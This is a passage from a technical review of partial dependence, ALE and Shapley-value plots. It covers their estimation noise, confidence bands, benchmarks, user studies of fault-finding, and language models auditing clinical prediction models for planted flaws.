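Merging two neighbouring bins with the same average slope adds nothing to the second part, while merging bins with different slopes increases it. RHALE therefore searches for the bins with the least measured variance, weighted by width, with a small discount for bins that contain many rows. In the example with 60 rows, it put six bins in the wavy region and one in the flat region. In a test with 500 rows and a function made of five straight pieces, it was more accurate than every fixed number of bins tested.

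RHALE's default settings require each bin to hold at least 5% of the rows. This reduces noise, but it would hide a reversal among the oldest 2% of patients, because RHALE averages their slopes with those of younger patients. The method also relies on derivatives, so it doesn't work for ordinary tree models.

*Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models* (Chang and Chang, 2025) proposes an estimator, A2D2E, that needs no derivatives. A2D2E places a small cube around each row, with one dimension per feature, and predicts at every corner, whereas ALE makes two predictions per row. The row's slope is the average prediction on the high side of the plotted feature minus the average on the low side, divided by the width of the cube. As the bins and the cube shrink, the curve approaches the same target as ALE. A cube in p dimensions has 2^p corners, so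 with 20 features the full design needs about a million predictions per row.

The table gives the average error of A2D2E, ALE and DALE (the derivative-based version of ALE) over 100 samples of 1,000 rows. The test used a known function that changes slowly near the data and rapidly away from it.

| Number of bins | 1 | 5 | 10 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | 79.97 | 10.03 | 4.64 | 5.00 |
| DALE | 3.15 | 1.62 | 3.09 | 5.01 |
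| A2D2E | 3.14 | 1.60 | 3.08 | 4.99 |

With wide bins, ALE is less accurate because it uses predictions away from the data. All three methods are equally noisy with 40 bins, so the choice of estimator no longer matters. A2D2E has the lowest error in every column, but its lead over DALE is far smaller than the margins of error. Its practical advantage is that it also works for models without useful derivatives.

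Another of their experiments shows how noise can make ALE less accurate. They trained nearest-neighbour models, which predict the average outcome of the most similar training rows, on six additive functions. PD and ALE have the same true curve for such functions. With independent features, PD was more accurate than ALE on all six. With features correlated at about 0.98, ALE was more accurate on four and PD on two. For one of those two, the dataset had 300 rows and ALE used 40 bins, so each bin held seven or eight rows. Chang and Chang also found that ALE curves for a feature with no effect varied widely between samples, so a single ALE plot could suggest an effect that isn't there.

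The A2D2E paper acknowledges that its method gains little over ALE when the model behaves well away from the data, and that ALE then takes less computation. For a tree model, a reasonable alternative is to draw ALE with, say, 10, 20 and 40 bins and mark the number of rows in each bin. A jump that keeps the same position and height in all three plots probably comes from the model.

### Noise in Shapley values

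Influence plots have no bins, but each dot is itself an estimate. One source of error is the background sample, which supplies values for the unknown features. The calculations in this part were made here for the running example and are not published results. The influence of x2 is the average, over background rows b, of

0.05 (x2 − x2ᵇ)(x1 + x1ᵇ − 10)

For the row with x1 = 12 and x2 = 45, this averages −2.55 over the whole population, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 across background rows. The standard error is 0.26 with 100 background rows and 0.08 with 1,000. With three rows it is 1.5, large enough to explain why the earlier three-row example gave −1.8.

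If all the dots use the same background sample, their errors are correlated. In this example, the errors shift and tilt the whole band of dots slightly, so they can't produce a bump. If the software draws new background rows for each dot, the errors are independent and scatter the dots vertically, which a reader could mistake for an interaction. Checking that the influences add up to the prediction doesn't reveal these errors, because exact Shapley values always add up to the difference between the prediction and the background sample's average prediction, whichever sample is used.

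The other source of error is approximate calculation. With many features, software often averages over a random sample of the orders in which features can be revealed. For the same row, revealing x2 first changes the expected prediction by −1.6, and revealing it after x1 changes it by −3.5. Averaging over ten random orders gives a standard error of 0.3, and 100 orders reduce it to about 0.1. The difference between the two changes is the interaction, so this noise is largest where interactions are strong. For a feature without interactions, every order gives the same result if the background averages are exact.

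Repeating the calculation with another background sample and another random seed shows how much of the scatter is noise. It doesn't reveal the error in Tree SHAP's approximate branch weights, because that error is the same in every run. The advice about training rows doesn't apply to SHAP values, since Heiß and colleagues cite earlier work in which these were biased on training data.

### Confidence bands

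A band around a curve can describe uncertainty about this model's curve or about the curve that retrained models would give. For the first kind, Gkolemis and colleagues derive a standard error for DALE. With bins of equal width w, and with sₖ² for the variance of the slopes among the nₖ rows of bin k,

variance of the curve = w² Σₖ sₖ²/nₖ

where the sum runs over the bins up to the point in question. The same calculation, with each bin's own width, works for the earlier ALE table of ten invented rows. The curve rises by 10.0 from one end to the other, with a standard error of 0.63. (RHALE's band, which shows differences between rows, doesn't shrink towards zero as the data grow.)

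For the second kind, *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data Generating Process* (Molnar, Freiesleben and König, 2023) proposes retraining the model several times and averaging the PD curves. The usual formula for the variance of an average makes the band too narrow, because resampled training sets share many rows. The paper's correction multiplies the variance between the k curves by 1/k + c instead of 1/k, where c is the number of test rows divided by the number of training rows. With 15 refits, each on 80% of the data, the corrected band is 2.2 times as wide as the uncorrected one.

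Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, tested such bands by counting how often a nominal 95% interval contained the average curve of retrained models. Over 1,000 simulated repetitions, the uncorrected intervals generally contained that curve far less than 95% of the time.

They also studied missing data. Many analysts fill each gap once, for instance with the feature's average, and treat the filled-in value as real. This hardly biased the PD curves, but it made the intervals too narrow. Filling the gaps 10 to 40 times with different plausible values, and repeating the analysis on each copy, mostly brought the intervals' coverage close to 95%.

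Cavus and colleagues resample a fixed set of nearly equally accurate models, so their interval leaves out the noise from the choice of rows. Bands based on several models show whether a bump in the deployed model's curve is typical, not whether it is real. If the deployed model's curve leaves the range of the individual refits, the model does something that its retrained versions don't, and the reason is worth investigating.

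### How far a small change can move a curve

The limit for PD from Baniecki and colleagues, described earlier, is 0.1 if predictions are probabilities and 5% of the rows change. This is higher than it needs to be, since changing 5% of the rows can't move an average of probabilities by more than 0.05.

For ALE, the limit is

2L × (v − v₀) × D

where L is the steepest slope of the model, v − v₀ is the distance from the start of the curve, and D is the largest change in the distribution of the other features among rows with the same value of the plotted feature. The limit grows along the curve because errors accumulate. It doesn't apply to tree models, whose jumps are infinitely steep.

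They also derive limits on how far each curve can move when the model changes. PD can't move by more than the largest difference between the two models' predictions, including predictions for combinations of feature values that fall outside the data. For ALE, the limit is the largest difference between the models' slopes, multiplied by the distance along the curve. Models with similar predictions can have very different slopes, so similar predictions are a weaker guarantee of similar ALE curves than of similar PD curves.

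Baniecki and colleagues added random noise to the weights of neural networks trained on six datasets, one layer after another, and redrew the plots. In practice, the ALE curves often changed much less than the PD and marginal curves. The researchers count this against ALE, because a plot should look different when the model is badly damaged. Part of the reason may be that ALE measures only how the prediction changes as a feature changes, so damage that raises every prediction by the same amount doesn't change the curve's shape. An owner comparing two versions of a model should therefore compare their average predictions as well as their ALE curves.

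All of this concerns accidental error, but people can also make these plots misleading on purpose.

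## Whether the plots find faults in practice

A plot can describe a model accurately without helping anyone find the model's faults, and researchers have tested whether plots are accurate far more often than whether they help people find faults. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, a September 2026 benchmark by Selbæk and Hammer, compares the accuracy of all three methods by rebuilding a model's predictions from its plots.

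### Rebuilding predictions from the plots

Selbæk and Hammer centre every feature's curve so that it averages zero over the training data. To rebuild the prediction for a row, they add the height of each curve at the row's value to the average prediction. In the running example, the partial dependence (PD) lines contribute 12.0 and −2.5 for the row with x1 = 12 and x2 = 45. Adding these to the average prediction of 234.1 gives a rebuilt prediction of 243.6, while the model predicts 243.5.

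Accumulated local effects (ALE) curves work in the same way. An influence plot has dots instead of a curve, so Selbæk and Hammer divide the dots into 20 bins of equal size and connect the bin averages. They also include LIME, which fits a small linear model to the predictions around one row. The score measures how much of the variance in the model's predictions on held-out rows the rebuilt predictions reproduce. A perfect match scores 1, and a score below zero means predicting the average for every row would have been better.

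The benchmark covers 13 real datasets, 9 synthetic designs and four kinds of model: random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. The table gives the average scores on the real datasets.

| Method | Curves as drawn | With one fitted multiplier per curve | With heights shuffled along each curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
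| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |

SHAP beat PD on 12 of the 13 datasets. The difference between PD and ALE could easily be chance (p = 0.78). Selbæk and Hammer suggest that the correlations in real data help ALE while the interactions hurt it, and that the two effects roughly cancel, but they didn't test this.

Multiplying each curve by a fitted constant shrinks SHAP's lead over PD from 0.096 to 0.018, so most of the lead seems to come from the scale of the curves, not their shape. Shape matters more to an owner looking for a reversal or a jump. The benchmark does respond to shape, since shuffling the heights along each curve, which keeps their sizes but breaks their link to the feature's values, makes the scores fall below zero.

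The benchmark includes a proof that, when features are independent, no sum of single-feature curves can do better than the PD curves. PD leaves out only interactions, which average zero at every value of every feature, so no single-feature curve can capture them. SHAP did worse than PD on all five synthetic designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average.

Correlation between features makes PD curves less accurate, and how much depends on the model. With a correlation of 0.85 between every pair of features, the curves reproduced 0.885 of the variance for gradient boosting and 0.905 for random forests, but only 0.541 for neural networks and 0.623 for support vector machines. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the difference to the extreme predictions that smooth models, unlike trees, can make away from the data, but they haven't tested that explanation directly.

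Fitting the multipliers is an easy way to check for this problem. With independent features, it barely changed the PD score, except for random forests, where it lowered the score by 1.5% to 4.1%. With a correlation of 0.85, it raised the neural networks' score by 59%. A large gain from fitting the multipliers is therefore reason to suspect that off-data combinations are distorting the PD curves.

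### What the score leaves out

A high benchmark score is weak evidence that a plot would reveal a fault. In the running example, the PD curves reproduce 98.2% of the variance in the predictions, while the ALE curves and the averaged influences both reproduce 99.96% (these figures are new calculations, not published results). The benchmark would therefore rank PD last, yet only PD shows the straight-line response that every row has. The bend in the other two curves raises their scores.

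One of the benchmark's controls supports the same conclusion. To check that SHAP's lead didn't come from the binning, Selbæk and Hammer binned the model's predictions themselves and averaged them at each feature value, which gives the marginal plot. With fitted multipliers, this plot scored 0.781, only 0.024 below PD. They reasonably conclude that binning alone doesn't explain SHAP's lead. But the marginal plot can slope steeply for a feature that the model ignores, and this hardly lowers its score.

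The score also gives little weight to rare faults, because it averages over rows. A curve that smoothed away a reversal among the oldest 2% of patients would lower its score very little. Averaging the dots of an influence plot into a curve discards their vertical spread, which is the main information the plot adds to PD and ALE.

Selbæk and Hammer left out one real dataset, magic_telescope. For the support vector machine trained on it, the predictions rebuilt from PD were far worse than a constant guess, and this case dominated every average that included it. They acknowledge that the exclusion removes the clearest real example of the failure described by their theory. This case would also interest a model's owner most, since a PD curve that far off suggests that the model makes extreme predictions on unusual inputs.

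Other ways of scoring explanations can be less reliable. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by a known amount and checked whether six scores rated the intact version as better. Their own score did so 97% of the time. Two established scores, which give better ratings to explanations that concentrate on few features, rated the damaged version as better about two-thirds of the time.

### Data scientists and six built-in problems

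Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), tested whether people notice faults when given the plots. They gave each of 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Six had an additive model and its own curves, which PD and ALE would reproduce up to a vertical shift. The other five had a boosted tree model with SHAP dependence plots. Both groups also saw feature rankings and explanations of single predictions.

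The researchers had built six problems into the task and asked a question about each.

| Problem | Participants who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| An age of 38 replaced the true age for 10% of the high earners | 4 |
| Federal employment appeared under three different names | 1 |
| Two features recorded the same information about education | 3 |
| Weekly working hours came in arbitrary bands | 3 |
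| The data were from 1994, and the question was about using the model now | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified people were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

People can tell without a feature-effect plot that data from 1994 are old or that 20 cases are few. On the four problems that concern particular features, the participants noticed the problem in 11 of 44 attempts, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing.

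The plots showed the false ages as a sharp spike at 38. One participant saw the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with the SHAP plot, and reported complete confidence. This agreement was not evidence that the model was sound, because the error was in the data as well as in the model.

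Kaur and colleagues then used the same models in a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience. Only 1.9% could accurately explain the vertical axis of the feature plots, and another 7.5% could partly explain it. Nearly half didn't understand it at all. The misreadings of influence plots described earlier are those of readers who at least know what the dots measure, and most of these respondents didn't.

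About half of the participants saw rankings and single-row explanations in which the researchers had swapped the feature names, so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about it and rated it just as ready for deployment. Overall, about two-thirds of participants rated the model favourably for deployment. People with more years of machine-learning experience tended to give lower ratings.

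People who had the additive model's curves read the visualisations more accurately and reported less mental effort than those who had SHAP. This supports the argument that a simple curve is easier to explain, but the two groups also had different models and software.

### Do the plots help at all?

None of Kaur and colleagues' participants worked without plots, so their results can't show whether the plots helped. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) added that comparison for the false ages in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They recruited 80 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and divided them into four groups of 20. For each question, workers saw scatter plots for one income model, with 1,000 dots per feature, and judged whether the model had a bug. They answered 15 practice questions with feedback, then 15 test questions without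 it.

| What the plots showed | Correct answers (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| SHAP values | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| The additive model's own contributions | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| LIME values | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| Predictions only | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

SHAP and the additive model both did clearly better than predictions alone, with no significant difference between them. This is direct evidence that feature-effect plots can help people find a fault, even people without training in data science. But it covers only one fault, and the workers had practised on it, whereas an owner checking a new model doesn't know what the bug will look like.

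Before the study, Chen and colleagues trained small neural networks to answer the same questions from the same information. With 1,000 rows, the networks answered correctly every time from either SHAP values or the additive model's contributions. The plots therefore contained enough information to find the bug, but people still missed it or raised a false alarm about a third of the time. With ten rows, the networks' accuracy fell to 84% and 88%.

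The networks' accuracy also depended on how many of the relevant people had the false age. When 30% did, the networks were always right. At 10%, the share Kaur and colleagues reported using, average accuracy fell to 82% with SHAP and 75% with the additive model, and it varied widely between runs.

Another experiment tested whether 80 workers could tell which way a prediction would move. For each question, they saw the height, length and predicted price of a piece of furniture, and judged whether a greater length would raise the predicted price. Workers shown SHAP values were right 41% of the time, compared with 49% for those shown no explanation and 69% for those shown LIME values, which describe the model's slope around that data point.

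Like the tests by Bilodeau and colleagues, this is evidence against relying on a single SHAP value, but not against using the full plot. The workers saw only one item from each model, and the price formulas had no interactions, so a full plot would have shown the right direction.

### A feature that never reached the model

Google's What-If Tool lets users change a model's inputs and see how its predictions change. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes how a researcher used the software on a regression model already in production. The researcher loaded 2,000 test rows, edited some by hand, and looked at how the prediction changed across each feature's range. For one feature, the curve was completely flat in every row the researcher checked, although the feature should have had a large effect.

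The cause was a bug in the surrounding code, which had gone unnoticed for some time and kept the feature from reaching the model during live predictions. Engineers call this training-serving skew, a difference between a model's inputs in training and in use.

Wexler and colleagues call these curves PD plots, but they were individual curves, each for a single row. Flat curves in every row are stronger evidence than a flat average, which can result from opposite effects that cancel, as in the two-group example. ALE and the usual Shapley values would also have shown no effect for this feature. A marginal plot probably would have shown an effect, because the missing feature could still be correlated with others that did reach the model.

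The curves exposed the bug only because the tool queried the model running in production. Plots from the training code, where the feature was still present, would have looked normal, so an owner who draws plots once, after training, can't find this kind of fault.

The same paper describes a software engineer who compared two versions of a health model and found that the code for one had swapped the first and last measurements. The engineer discovered this from the size of the predictions and a scatter plot of the training data, not from a feature-effect plot. Both stories come from the tool's makers, who had no reason to collect cases in which it missed something.

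### Searching for surprising curves

Individual curves show faults that averages hide, but a dataset with 10,000 rows and 50 features has 500,000 of them. Inouye, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Dependence Plots*, propose letting a program pick out the most surprising ones. The owner first states what an acceptable curve looks like, and the program scores each curve by its distance from the nearest acceptable one:

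score = smallest value of ∫ [f(v, cᵢ) − h(v)]² dv over all acceptable curves h

If predictions should rise with the feature, the acceptable curves are those that never fall. The acceptable curves can also be defined as straight lines or as curves below a given steepness. The owner can also compare the model with an older one that experts have checked, and look for the row where the two curves differ most.

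In the running example, suppose the owner expects the prediction to rise with x2 between 40 and 60. Every row with x1 above 5 meets this expectation and scores zero. For a row with x1 = 4, the curve falls by 0.1 per unit, the nearest acceptable curve is a flat line, and the score is 6.7. The program would therefore single out the reversed rows, although they make up only 0.6% of the data. Methods that split the data into regions tend to miss groups that small. The owner has to specify the direction, because a falling straight line is still monotonic and a search for curves that change direction would miss it.

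Inouye and colleagues tried the search on German loan data with a random forest, a boosted tree model and a neural network, all about 62% accurate. They looked for the least monotonic curve among 100 applicants. Even the worst curves of the two tree models were nearly monotonic, while the neural network's went up and down. Curves are often chosen for inspection by their variance, but the PD and individual curves with the highest variance didn't show this difference. The curves the search found are also individual curves, so the comparison shows the value of a better selection rule more than a weakness of the curves.

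The program can also vary several features at once. It starts with the single feature that gives the highest score, then repeatedly adjusts the mix of two features at a time, up to a limit that keeps the plot readable. On artificial models whose best answer was known, it found that answer in 97% to 100% of trials.

Another example used a model trained on records of reoffending and compared each person's curve with the curve for the same person with race changed. The program found a case in which the effect of time served on predicted risk depended on race. The model predicted higher risk for one race at some lengths of time served, and higher risk for the other race at different lengths.

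A search for the worst curve always returns a result, which may be a combination of features that can't occur. Inouye and colleagues therefore let the user limit the curves to regions where the training data are reasonably dense, or remove the limit to test how the model behaves elsewhere. The score doesn't measure how many rows share the problem, so the model's owner still has to count them. The researchers did not run a user study.

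### Language models as auditors

A program can find the largest jump in a curve, but judging whether the jump makes sense takes some knowledge of the subject, which is the reason to use a language model. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) gave GPT-4 the curves of additive models one at a time, and GPT-4 identified the largest jump in 27 of 31. Language models have improved greatly since then, and recent ones can also query the model under test instead of only reading its curves.

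Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested this with planted faults. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made 24 faulty copies, each with one of these flaws:

- Predicted risk was too low for a subgroup defined by two or three conditions, covering 6% to 13% of patients.
- An established risk factor had its effect reversed.
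- Predicted risk jumped up or down at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke began.

GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each. It could get predictions for any inputs it chose but couldn't see the models themselves, and its instructions didn't mention planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits of faulty models.

A conventional script that looked for jumps of at least 0.5 log odds in the partial dependence curves of age, blood pressure and time since onset found all 24 planted flaws. This is some of the best evidence that partial dependence can catch such flaws. But the researchers wrote the script knowing which kinds of flaw to expect, and gave it a list of established risk factors that the language model didn't have.

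The script searched combinations of conditions directly to find the subgroups rather than relying on PD, which averages over all patients and can understate an effect limited to a few. Suppose the model lowers the log odds by 1 for patients over 75 with an irregular heartbeat, and 20% of all patients have an irregular heartbeat. The PD curve for age then drops by only 0.2 at 75, although the individual curves of patients with an irregular heartbeat drop by the full 1.

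False alarms were the language model's main weakness. It made 1,089 reports specific enough to check, about 11 per audit, and 60% of them failed the check. Most of the failures described something real but small, nearly always a minor step in a tree-based model. About 15% of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. A reported step passed if the PD curve jumped by at least 0.25 log odds at the reported place, and a model's owner could apply the same test before acting on a report.

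The language model also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the models without planted flaws. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships, so even an accurate description of a model is poor evidence about patients.

The companion study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), used neural networks trained on simulated patients. In all six attempts, the language model found a subgroup with distorted predictions that made up only about 4% of patients. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with no planted relationship. It did as well with predictions alone as with the network's internal weights. PD, ALE and the usual Shapley values also need only predictions, so an owner who can't see inside a purchased model may be at little disadvantage.

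There appears to be no published study comparing how well PD, ALE and influence plots reveal faults planted in models. The fault-finding tests described here didn't use ALE, except in the sense that an additive model's own curves have the same shape as its ALE curves. The case for using ALE to find faults therefore rests on mathematics and on simulations such as Apley and Zhu's, with no direct evidence from people or programs searching for a fault.
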